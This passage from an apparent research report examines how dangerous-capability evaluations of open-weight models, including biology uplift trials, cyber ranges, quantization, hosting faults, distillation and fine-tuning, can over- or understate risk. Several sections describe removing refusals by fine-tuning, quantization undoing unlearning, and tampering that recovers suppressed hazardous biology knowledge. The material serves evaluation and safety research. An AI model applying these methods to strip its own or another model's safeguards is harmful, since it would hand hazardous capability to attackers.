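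If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and then done as well as those 29, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who arrived at the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The analysis covers only the AI group, so it explains why assisted novices failed but not how much better than the internet group they would have done with correct advice. Joe Torres, a leader of the trial, similarly told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

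Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published.

The dispute about manual skill predates the trial. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that instructions have been available for decades and that carrying them out is the hard part. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching an experienced worker and failing many times. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on speed, angle and temperature, and students may need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

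In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. In their view, people can put the essentials of such a project into words, so a language model can pass them on. In their tests, three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

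Brent and McKelvey's evidence shows that the models could describe the work, but not that a novice could do it from the description, since nobody carried out the instructions as part of the test. The bomb-maker is a single case from chemistry, and people who tried something similar and failed are less likely to become known. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting its genetic material into cells and hoping.

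Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, divide the disputed skill into parts in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They estimate that a person can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to run a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think that critics treat these skills as one barrier, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones. Outsiders can't easily check that last claim, because defending it fully in public would require describing the route.

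Results from the trial support parts of both positions. Many participants failed the pipetting test at first, and on the second day Active Site had to introduce an easier standard so that people could move on, which fits Olvera's account. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, a task that biologists usually learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text describes poorly. A lack of basic manual skill seems to slow novices more than it stops them, at least in a well-equipped laboratory. There is much less evidence on harder skills, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, because eight weeks is too short to acquire them.

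### Who gains from a model's knowledge

A simple calculation shows how the same knowledge can matter little to one person and a great deal to another. Suppose someone succeeds only if they know what to do, have the materials and can carry out the work, and that these have independent probabilities *k*, *m* and *e*. If a model raises *k* from *k₀* to *k₁*, the chance of success rises by

(*k₁* − *k₀*) · *m* · *e*.

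If a model raises *k* from 20 to 80 percent for a novice whose *m* · *e* is 1 percent, the novice's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent, a fourfold increase that still leaves failure almost certain. If the model raises *k* from 50 to 80 percent for a technician who has a laboratory and whose *m* · *e* is 40 percent, the technician's chance rises from 20 to 32 percent. This uplift is smaller as a ratio but twenty times larger in percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show that even an uplift ratio is a poor guide to danger unless one knows who the user is. The total risk also depends on how many people of each kind would try.

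Knowledge tests overstate the danger when *m* or *e* is close to zero, or when the user could find the same information elsewhere. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. A project with many failed attempts also needs someone who will keep going for months, and a model's test score doesn't measure that persistence.

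The tests understate the danger from people who already have skill and access. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can ask a precise question, spot a wrong answer and try again. Neither their trial nor Zhang and colleagues' trial measured uplift for trained biologists. An earlier version of the RAND paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, June 2025), criticises existing benchmarks for leaving out the help AI can give people who are already skilled.

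The tests also miss help that isn't an answer to a question. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a standard cloning procedure over several rounds of real experiments. People ran the experiments, and the model used the results to propose the next changes. A question with one right answer can't measure this kind of gradual improvement. However, better results for professionals don't show that a novice could achieve the same.

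Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. The user needs less practical expertise, but people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that the work doesn't establish that novices could use such a system for anything dangerous. If similar services become common, though, a written test could become a better guide to harm, because there would be fewer physical obstacles to carrying out a good plan.

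### Simulated networks and real ones

Cyber evaluators can test something closer to the harmful act than biology evaluators can. An exploit that works on an isolated copy of a program will often work on the same version elsewhere, whereas a harmless virus is only a stand-in for a dangerous one. Tests of attacks on whole networks resemble real attacks less closely than tests on single programs do.

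Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, can make an attack look easier than it would be on a real network. A range has to be beatable, so its designers build in at least one route to the goal, such as the 32-step route in "The Last Ones". An agent that searches long enough will find something, but a well-maintained company network may contain no complete route. Most ranges also lack active defenders.

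Ranges can also make an attack look harder than it is, because the agent works alone. A criminal could choose an easier target, supply a stolen password or take over at a step the agent can't manage. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through "The Last Ones", a person who could do the next step might have helped it continue. A trial could directly measure how much an AI agent helps by giving people of different skill levels the same range, with and without the agent, much as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work.

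## Is the version that was tested the version that people run?

A trial or a simulated attack tests one version of a model, but people may later run a different version. Their version may store the parameters less precisely to fit on a smaller machine, or run on a hosting company's servers with faulty software. It may also be a smaller model trained to imitate the original.

### How much memory a model needs

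Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, so that it needs less memory, at some possible cost in quality. The parameters alone take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The text the model is working on needs additional memory.

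Moonshot released K3 only in the smallest of these sizes. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights, lists their format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits. Moonshot trained the model with this rounding in place from the first stage of fine-tuning onward, so the model could adjust to it. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release that the files total 1.56 terabytes. They exceed 1.4 terabytes because the format adds a scaling factor for each small group of parameters and Moonshot kept some parts of the model at 16 bits.

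Other developers have made "8-bit" copies of K3, but these can't be more accurate than the release. Atomic Chat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* explains that all its copies start from the 4-bit original because Moonshot published no other version. An attacker therefore can't download a more precise K3 than the one evaluators have.

Smaller copies do lose accuracy. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes compressed models and the software to run them, compares several with the release:

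| Copy of Kimi K3 | Size | Average bits per parameter | Same top choice of next token as the release | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to Moonshot's release | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 100% | 1.46 |
| Larger 2-bit copy | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| Smaller 2-bit copy | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| Smallest 1-bit copy | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 2.58 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. That mean is 69 percent for the release and 39 percent for the smallest copy. The method of compression matters as much as the size. Unsloth reports that another group's copy, slightly larger than Unsloth's smallest, has a perplexity of 54.56, or a mean probability of less than 2 percent. Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, and perplexity does not measure performance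 on tasks. Many token changes only alter the wording, but a single wrong token can make an exploit fail.

### Who can run each copy

The published K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model with the serving software vLLM. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for efficient service. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* describes a 2.5-bit copy, made by a group called QuantTrio, that fits on one server with eight older H200 processors. Unsloth's smallest copy needs about 610 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth says it can run on a powerful desktop workstation, or on a Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 gigabytes.

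A test of the full K3 therefore overstates what someone with only a workstation can run. Speed also limits that person. Unsloth gives a speed of about 20 tokens per second for a single user on Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, at which a million tokens of output take 14 hours. The large token budgets that institutes use in cyber tests would take a lone user far longer.

But a lone user can rent the full model. Seven companies offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a run with 99 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost about $312, without any discount for reread text. Renters give up some privacy and control, since a host can keep records, add filters or ban them. The small copies matter most to people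 who want to avoid that, or who want to run a modified model that no host offers.

The same test may understate what a well-funded group can do with the model. Such a group can make many more attempts than the ten that the British and American institutes allowed on their simulated network, and it has the hardware to train the model further. It gains no numerical precision, because the tested and public versions of K3 both use 4 bits.

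### How much ability compression costs

Compressing a model from 8 bits to 4 can lower its scores on ordinary tests only slightly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two copies of A.X K2, an open-weight model from the Korean company SK Telecom, on eleven tests in Korean and English. The 8-bit copy needs 646 gigabytes of memory and averages 78.95 percent, while the 4-bit copy needs 370 gigabytes and averages 78.19 percent. The 4-bit copy needs more than half as much memory as the 8-bit copy because SK Telecom compressed only the "experts", the specialised blocks that hold most of the parameters.

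Losses in mathematics were larger than the average. The 4-bit copy lost 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 2.4 points on the harder MATH test, but only 0.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. It gained 1.2 points on the programming test HumanEval, but that is only two of 164 problems and probably chance. Mathematics may have suffered more because a solution has many dependent steps, so a small early error can spoil the rest, whereas a multiple-choice question about a fact requires recalling only one thing correctly. If so, compression should lower scores more on tests of exploit development than on tests of biological knowledge. The comparison can't confirm this because it included no dangerous tasks and used the base model, before any training to follow instructions, use tools or refuse.

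Long agent tasks could magnify a small loss in reliability from compression. An agent that must get 200 steps right in a row finishes 37 percent of the time if it is 99.5 percent reliable per step. At 99 percent it finishes 13 percent of the time, although a test of single steps would show a difference of only half a point. Real agents can notice and correct many of their mistakes, so the true loss is likely smaller. It also depends on whether compression weakens the ability to notice mistakes, which a test of short questions would not measure.

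### What CAISI's check on GLM-5.2 can detect

CAISI's 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 matched Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, which ruled out a major fault such as a corrupted file, the wrong prompt format or a limit that cut answers short. But this check is much less sensitive to small losses. CAISI's score on GPQA-Diamond was 91.4 percent, with a standard error of 2 points, so a true loss of 2 or 3 points, like A.X K2's in mathematics, would usually have gone unnoticed. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points on a single pass through the test.

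A match with the developer's score is also weak evidence about the effect of quantization if the developer tested the same compressed version. If Z.ai measured its scores through its own 8-bit service, CAISI's check compared one 8-bit copy with another. CAISI could have isolated the effect by running part of a test at both 16 and 8 bits on the same servers.

The check also can't exclude faults that appear only in agent work. The software may occasionally garble a tool call, lose part of the model's earlier reasoning or make errors when the text gets very long. CAISI could also have repeated an agent test. Z.ai's release post reports that GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A matching score would have been better evidence that GLM-5.2's 21.4 percent on ExploitBench reflects the model and not the servers.

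Even so, CAISI's choice suits its purpose, because most people who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai apparently get the 8-bit version, as do many who download the model, since that version needs half the memory. The uncertainty is a few points of ability, less than the gap of almost 17 points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench.

### Knowledge that returns after compression

Quantization can also make a model more dangerous than the tested version if the developer had trained it to forget dangerous knowledge. This training, called unlearning, usually makes only small changes to the weights to preserve the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase them. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. If the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change is lost. If it stores multiples of 0.01, they stay distinct. A 4-bit number has 16 possible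 values and an 8-bit number has 256, so compression to 4 bits is much more likely to undo the training than compression to 8 bits.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this on models that had been trained to forget news articles and passages from the Harry Potter books. Models trained with unlearning methods designed to protect general ability kept an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but had 83 percent after compression to 4 bits. Compression to 8 bits made little difference, as expected from the rounding argument.

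The effect should be weaker where unlearning changes the weights more, and the experiments were run on models that are small by today's standards. They also measured recall of memorised text, not laboratory skills or methods of attack, so the 83 percent figure does not estimate how much hazardous knowledge would return. Still, the result is reason enough for a test that takes little extra work. If a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model, evaluators should test a 4-bit copy as well as the original.

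The argument doesn't apply to knowledge that a model never acquired. For example, rounding the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can't teach it what was in the cyber-related data that Moonshot left out of its training.

Rounding might affect refusals the way it affects unlearning, since refusal training also adjusts weights that already hold the dangerous knowledge. K3's published weights should be fairly safe from this effect, because Moonshot ran the later stages of training with the 4-bit rounding in place. Nobody trained the model to cope with the much coarser rounding in the 1-bit and 2-bit copies. Those copies could refuse less than the original, refuse more, or answer harmful requests with nonsense. An evaluator could test this by giving each copy the same harmful requests and checking whether it answers and whether its answers are correct. Changes in refusals matter less for capability, because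 anyone able to run such a copy can probably also find one without refusals.

### The same weights on different servers

Hosting companies that serve the same weights can still deliver different quality. A host may compress the model further, limit text to a shorter length than the model can handle, use different sampling settings or run software with errors in it. New model designs make such errors more likely. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by developers of another widely used serving program, reports that K3's design departs from almost every convention that such software relies on. For example, the model overwrites part of its memory as it processes text, so the software can't treat that part like an ordinary record of earlier text.

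Differences in the software used to run the model especially affect agents. K3 occasionally produces a tool call in a format that its own software doesn't expect, and vLLM advises users to check each call and retry if it is malformed. If the host or scaffold doesn't do this, the call fails and the agent may fail the task. Moonshot AI also requires users to return the model's complete earlier reasoning with every new message, because it trained K3 to work that way. Software that discards the reasoning to save space would remove context that K3 was trained to use.

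Moonshot responded to such differences by releasing a public tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, for K3's predecessors. It sends the same tool-using requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It records whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and how many calls are malformed. A host that passes can still lower performance on long tasks, and the comparison depends on Moonshot's service being correct. But an evaluator who runs the tool before a test can rule out a common cause of failed agent runs.

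METR has to consider these problems because it tests open-weight models through outside hosts. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it must find a host with "stable, correct inference" that also keeps no data, since its tasks are private. The no-data requirement leaves METR with fewer hosts to choose from, whereas someone running a public benchmark can pick whichever host performs best. Host faults may therefore partly explain why the gap between open and closed models is wider on private benchmarks.

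On November 19, 2025, METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to its measurements and reported a 50 percent time horizon of just under an hour. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model is expected to complete 50 percent of the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

A simple model shows how far host faults could have lowered the figure. Suppose that the model's true time horizon is *h*, and that it succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability *h* / (*h* + *t*). This gives 50 percent at *t* = *h* and 80 percent at a quarter of that length, roughly the pattern in METR's results for models of that period. If the host also ruins a random share *f* of all runs, the success rate falls to 50 percent at

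*t* = *h* · (1 − 2*f*).

A host that spoiled one run in ten would shorten a 60-minute time horizon to 48 minutes. It would have had to spoil about 28 percent of runs to make a model as capable as GPT-5 score the same as K2 Thinking. METR first runs each model on a small set of practice tasks to find and fix spurious failures, and would probably have noticed a fault that large. The calculation assumes that faults affect short and long tasks equally. But if each call to the model has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal fault, 2 percent of runs with 20 calls would fail, compared with 18 percent of runs with 200 calls. Time horizons depend on the longer tasks, so faults could shorten them more than this calculation suggests.

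Other evidence also makes a large error unlikely. K2 Thinking, like K3, came out in a 4-bit format, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes as lossless, so a host had less reason to compress it further. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found the model only modestly better than the older DeepSeek V3.1 in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. But Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that early copies of the model had a fault in the system prompt, which Unsloth and Moonshot corrected together. METR published its figure 13 days after the model's release, when users were still finding problems of this kind. The figure is probably a slight underestimate of what the weights could do on well-configured servers.

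UK AISI and CAISI also had to test a hosted copy of Kimi K3, because they published their results four days before the weights came out. AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests on K3 once it could download the weights. Those tests would show whether the hosted and public versions perform alike.

### Small models trained on large ones

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often use it to make small versions of a large model, and the small ones are the easiest to run at home.

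A small distilled model keeps some abilities much better than others. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's written solutions. By DeepSeek's own figures, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while R1 scored 97.3 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives 25 percent, the small model scored 33.8 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent. The small model had therefore kept most of R1's skill at these mathematics problems but little of its scientific knowledge. It could learn a way of working through problems from R1's solutions, but it has room for far fewer facts than R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

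A result for the large model therefore doesn't carry over to the small one, and no single correction factor would fix this. An evaluator who scaled down R1's biology score by the loss in mathematics would greatly overestimate the small model's biology score. A poor biology score for the small model also wouldn't be evidence that R1 lacked the knowledge. People often call a distilled model by the name of the large one, which adds to the confusion.

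### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploits?

A developer may also train a large model on the outputs of a competitor's stronger model. The resulting model might match the stronger one on kinds of tasks that were common in its training data but do worse on hard new ones. General benchmarks would then overstate its dangerous capabilities.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training would explain why K3 does well on general tests but badly at developing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so any answers Moonshot collected from Fable would have included plenty of programming but few exploits.

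Moonshot's own results only partly support the general idea. K3 comes within a point of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two familiar tests, GPQA-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1. It falls behind on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, with 23.4 percent against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software tasks, K3 scored 42 percent, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39 and Fable 5 at 35. A model that could only imitate familiar work should have done badly on that test. Fable 5's score may be too low because its safeguards handed 35 percent of the tasks to a fallback, but no similar problem explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored below K3.

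How surprising K3's low ExploitBench score is depends on which models it is compared with. K3 scored about 32 percent, against an average of 76 percent for the leading US models. That 44-point gap looks strange because K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The score looks much less strange next to those of slightly older models. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, and CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1 percent on ExploitBench, only 6 points above K3. The two ExploitBench scores come from different rounds of testing, and GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the later round, so the true gap may be nearer 9 points. An ordinary difference in training could still explain a gap of that size.

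The Decoder supports its explanation by noting that the institutes tested the US models with their filters off, which revealed abilities that a competitor could hardly have copied through the public service. This shows that exploit skills would be hard to distil from those models, but not that Moonshot distilled anything. A developer that trained its model from scratch and did little training on exploit tasks would get the same pattern of scores. GLM-5.2 also failed to achieve full control of the target on any ExploitBench task, so the weakness isn't unique to K3.

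K3's other cyber result doesn't fit this explanation well. Filters that block exploit development would presumably also block attacks on whole networks, but K3 got further than GLM-5.2 through the simulated company network and completed it once. It must have learned those skills some other way, perhaps from general work with command lines and servers.

A better test would compare K3 with a suspected teacher on pairs of equally hard tasks, one that the teacher's public filters allow and one that they block. For example, one task could be to find and repair a memory error in a program, and the other to exploit the same error. If K3 matched the teacher on repairs but did worse on exploits, distillation would be more plausible, although a lack of exploit training could produce the same result. Settling the question would require evidence about Moonshot's training data.

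The mismatch matters more to an evaluator than its cause. K3 produced much worse exploits than its general scores suggested, so only direct cyber tests could show how good the published weights were at producing them. Those tests don't show how easily someone could add the missing skill by training the weights further.

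## How far can fine-tuning after release change the result?

Kimi K3's low exploit scores describe the weights as Moonshot published them. Anyone who downloads them can keep changing the model, or the software around it, long after an evaluator has finished. Some changes give the model new abilities, while others only bring out abilities it already had:

- Removing refusals reveals ability. It adds none, and a clumsy removal can damage the model.
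- Training on a dangerous field, such as virology or exploit development, can add facts and skills that the model lacked. It can also bring back knowledge that the developer had tried to suppress, which reveals ability instead of adding it.
- Better tools around unchanged weights, such as a new scaffold or a larger token budget, mostly reveal ability. A search engine does more, because it supplies facts that the weights don't contain.

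Hidden ability is already in the weights at release, so a thorough evaluator can look for it. To estimate what someone might add later, the evaluator has to either guess how much data, money and skill that person will have or do the training first.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final copy to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and actions, using the same system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning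 models.

They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser.

Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially. The clearest example is a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20 percent. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, the retrained model stayed below the expert baseline of 54 percent, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals, which revealed what the model already knew,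 and to browsing, which let it look up the rest. Teaching the model biology therefore contributed less to the gain.

Fine-tuning barely raised the model's cyber scores. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level ones held out of training, where the improvement was smaller than the margin of error. They also tried several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none raised its score by more than four percentage points.

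The two changes that had helped in biology were of little use here. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from poor general skills as an agent. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools or abandoned a promising approach too early.

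Part of the cyber evidence comes from tests on five simulated networks, where every model, including OpenAI's closed o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Those zero scores can't show whether fine-tuning made a model somewhat better.

Overall, the retrained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

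Fine-tuning gave gpt-oss only a small gain in cybersecurity, but the result may differ for the open-weight models of 2026. gpt-oss had already received extensive training as an agent, so more practice on puzzles did little for its main weakness. Kimi K3 seems to have the opposite problem, since it could finish a long simulated attack but developed exploits poorly. Training on exploits would address that weakness, so K3 might gain more than gpt-oss did, though only an experiment could confirm this.

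### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also leave the model alone and keep retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. They fitted the curve

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the success rate of one attempt and *α* describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If they are independent, *α* is 1. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, *α* is smaller and each further attempt helps less.

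The number of attempts needed to reach 75 percent is very sensitive to *α*. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, 14 would be enough. A result of 367 requires an *α* of about 0.44. An *α* of 0.50 would give about 170 attempts, and 0.40 would give about 630. The 10 percent is invented, but the sensitivity comes from the formula. The curve also assumes that the model would eventually solve every puzzle. If more than a quarter of the puzzles are beyond it, no number of attempts will reach 75 percent.

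Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive. They conclude from it only that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group using its own machines to search public source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

### What the study underestimates

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and covered some skills poorly, with many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds gave the model basic tools and did not divide work among several agents. The team also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data, which a determined attacker might try to do.

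OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not retrain the rivals or give them the same tools. By its own account, this underestimated the rivals' worst case. That makes the main conclusion, that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models, more convincing, because a rival that matches the retrained gpt-oss without special training would probably do at least as well after such training. But the study also underestimates what attackers could already do with open models in August 2025.

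Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the comparison with existing models. Small increases from each release can add up to a large one. If ten models in a row each score two points above the last, the frontier rises by 20 points, although no single release looks important. A developer therefore also needs a fixed danger threshold.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the experiment before release. METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented.

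METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. An early version of the test overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. Without the correction, gpt-oss would have looked more dangerous than it was, so outside review can also prevent false positives.

OpenAI only partly addressed the urgent recommendation to state clearly what would count as High capability. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to OpenAI's threshold for High capability.

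The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It first shared an early draft of the paper and test records from a different model, the closed o4-mini, which OpenAI had also retrained. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but says its conclusions did not change.

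METR also notes a risk that neither the experiment nor the review covered. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's assumed attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Other people would then have the added capability without needing the money or skill to produce it.

### What outsiders could repeat, and at what cost

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly, because OpenAI described its methods only in general terms, kept some of the training data private and did not publish the retrained weights. These precautions are reasonable, since publishing the weights would release the model whose dangers the study was meant to assess. But readers have to rely on OpenAI's account and METR's limited check.

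A government institute could run a similar experiment. A million dollars buys roughly 220,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor at about $4.50 an hour, the rate implied by a Princeton study of hacking agents. The training system and the data would be harder to get than the money. Retraining Kimi K3 would cost more than retraining gpt-oss-120b, because K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters.

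The Princeton study shows how much an outsider can learn for far less money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an older open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, eight hours on an H100 GPU, which cost less than $36, with no help from a stronger model or outside information. Its performance on 36 hacking puzzles from a high-school contest rose by more than 40 percent. The agent originally solved 58 percent of the puzzles in a single attempt, so a 40 percent gain would bring it to about 81 percent.

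They tried five kinds of improvement:

- They let the agent make more attempts.
- They let each attempt run for more steps.
- After a failure, they had the model rewrite the task prompt using what had gone wrong.
- They had the model redesign the agent's workflow.
- They trained the model on its own successful solutions.

Only the last of these methods changes the model's weights. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget, outperforming simple retries. OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts assumes that the attacker retries without learning from failures, so one who does learn might need fewer.

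Training the model on just 33 of its own solutions also helped. Because the model had found these solutions itself, the training could not have taught it facts from outside. More likely, it made the model more reliable at approaches it already used occasionally. With more rounds of training, the model's answers became less varied, which reduced the benefit of making many attempts.

Different baselines help explain why Wei and colleagues found a large gain and OpenAI found a small one. Wei and colleagues compared improved agents, many of which had several attempts, with an agent that had only one. OpenAI already allowed 12 attempts on hacking puzzles, so its baseline included much of the benefit of retrying. Wei and colleagues also used easier puzzles and a model with less training as an agent. Their result mainly shows that evaluations can underestimate a model when they allow a single attempt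 with a fixed prompt. It doesn't show that $36 would improve a 2026 model by 40 percent on difficult attacks.

The gains that take the fewest resources are possible only if the attacker can reset the target after each failure. An attacker targeting a live system has to improve the agent on practice targets first, which takes more resources.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until scores stop improving, and publish evidence that the scores have levelled off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) suggests that this matters more for tests of attack than of defence. Success on Cybench's hacking puzzles rose steadily with spending on each puzzle, while the strongest models came close to their best scores on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls.

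### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

A model may fail a biology test because it never learned the answers or because its developer suppressed them. Evaluators often can't tell which from prompts alone, but they can with a small amount of fine-tuning.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made 64 versions in which they had tried to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, using eight unlearning methods. They added one version that other researchers had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes the weights or the signals inside the model. The table gives accuracy on biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing scores 25 percent:

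| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning by ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearning by TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who had only prompted the second model would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. Tampering recovered about nine-tenths of what it had lost. The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 128 examples, far too few to teach the subject from scratch. The same kinds of tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, which is further evidence that the recovered knowledge was hidden and not new. TAR resisted tampering better, but it had damaged the model so much that the model's writing was often not fluent.

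An evaluator who tampers with a model by fine-tuning it can also usually get a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might extract, including attacks that nobody has tried yet. On 64 of the 65 altered models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. Staff at AISI then tested the models with an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The estimate is not an upper limit, though, because the best prompt attack on the original Llama 3 beat the best tampering attack by four points.

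All 65 models derive from one small model, and most are successive snapshots from the same eight training runs, so the results are less independent than those from 65 separately trained models would be. The test is also multiple-choice, so tampering might reveal much less about long agent tasks, where a model needs many skills at once.

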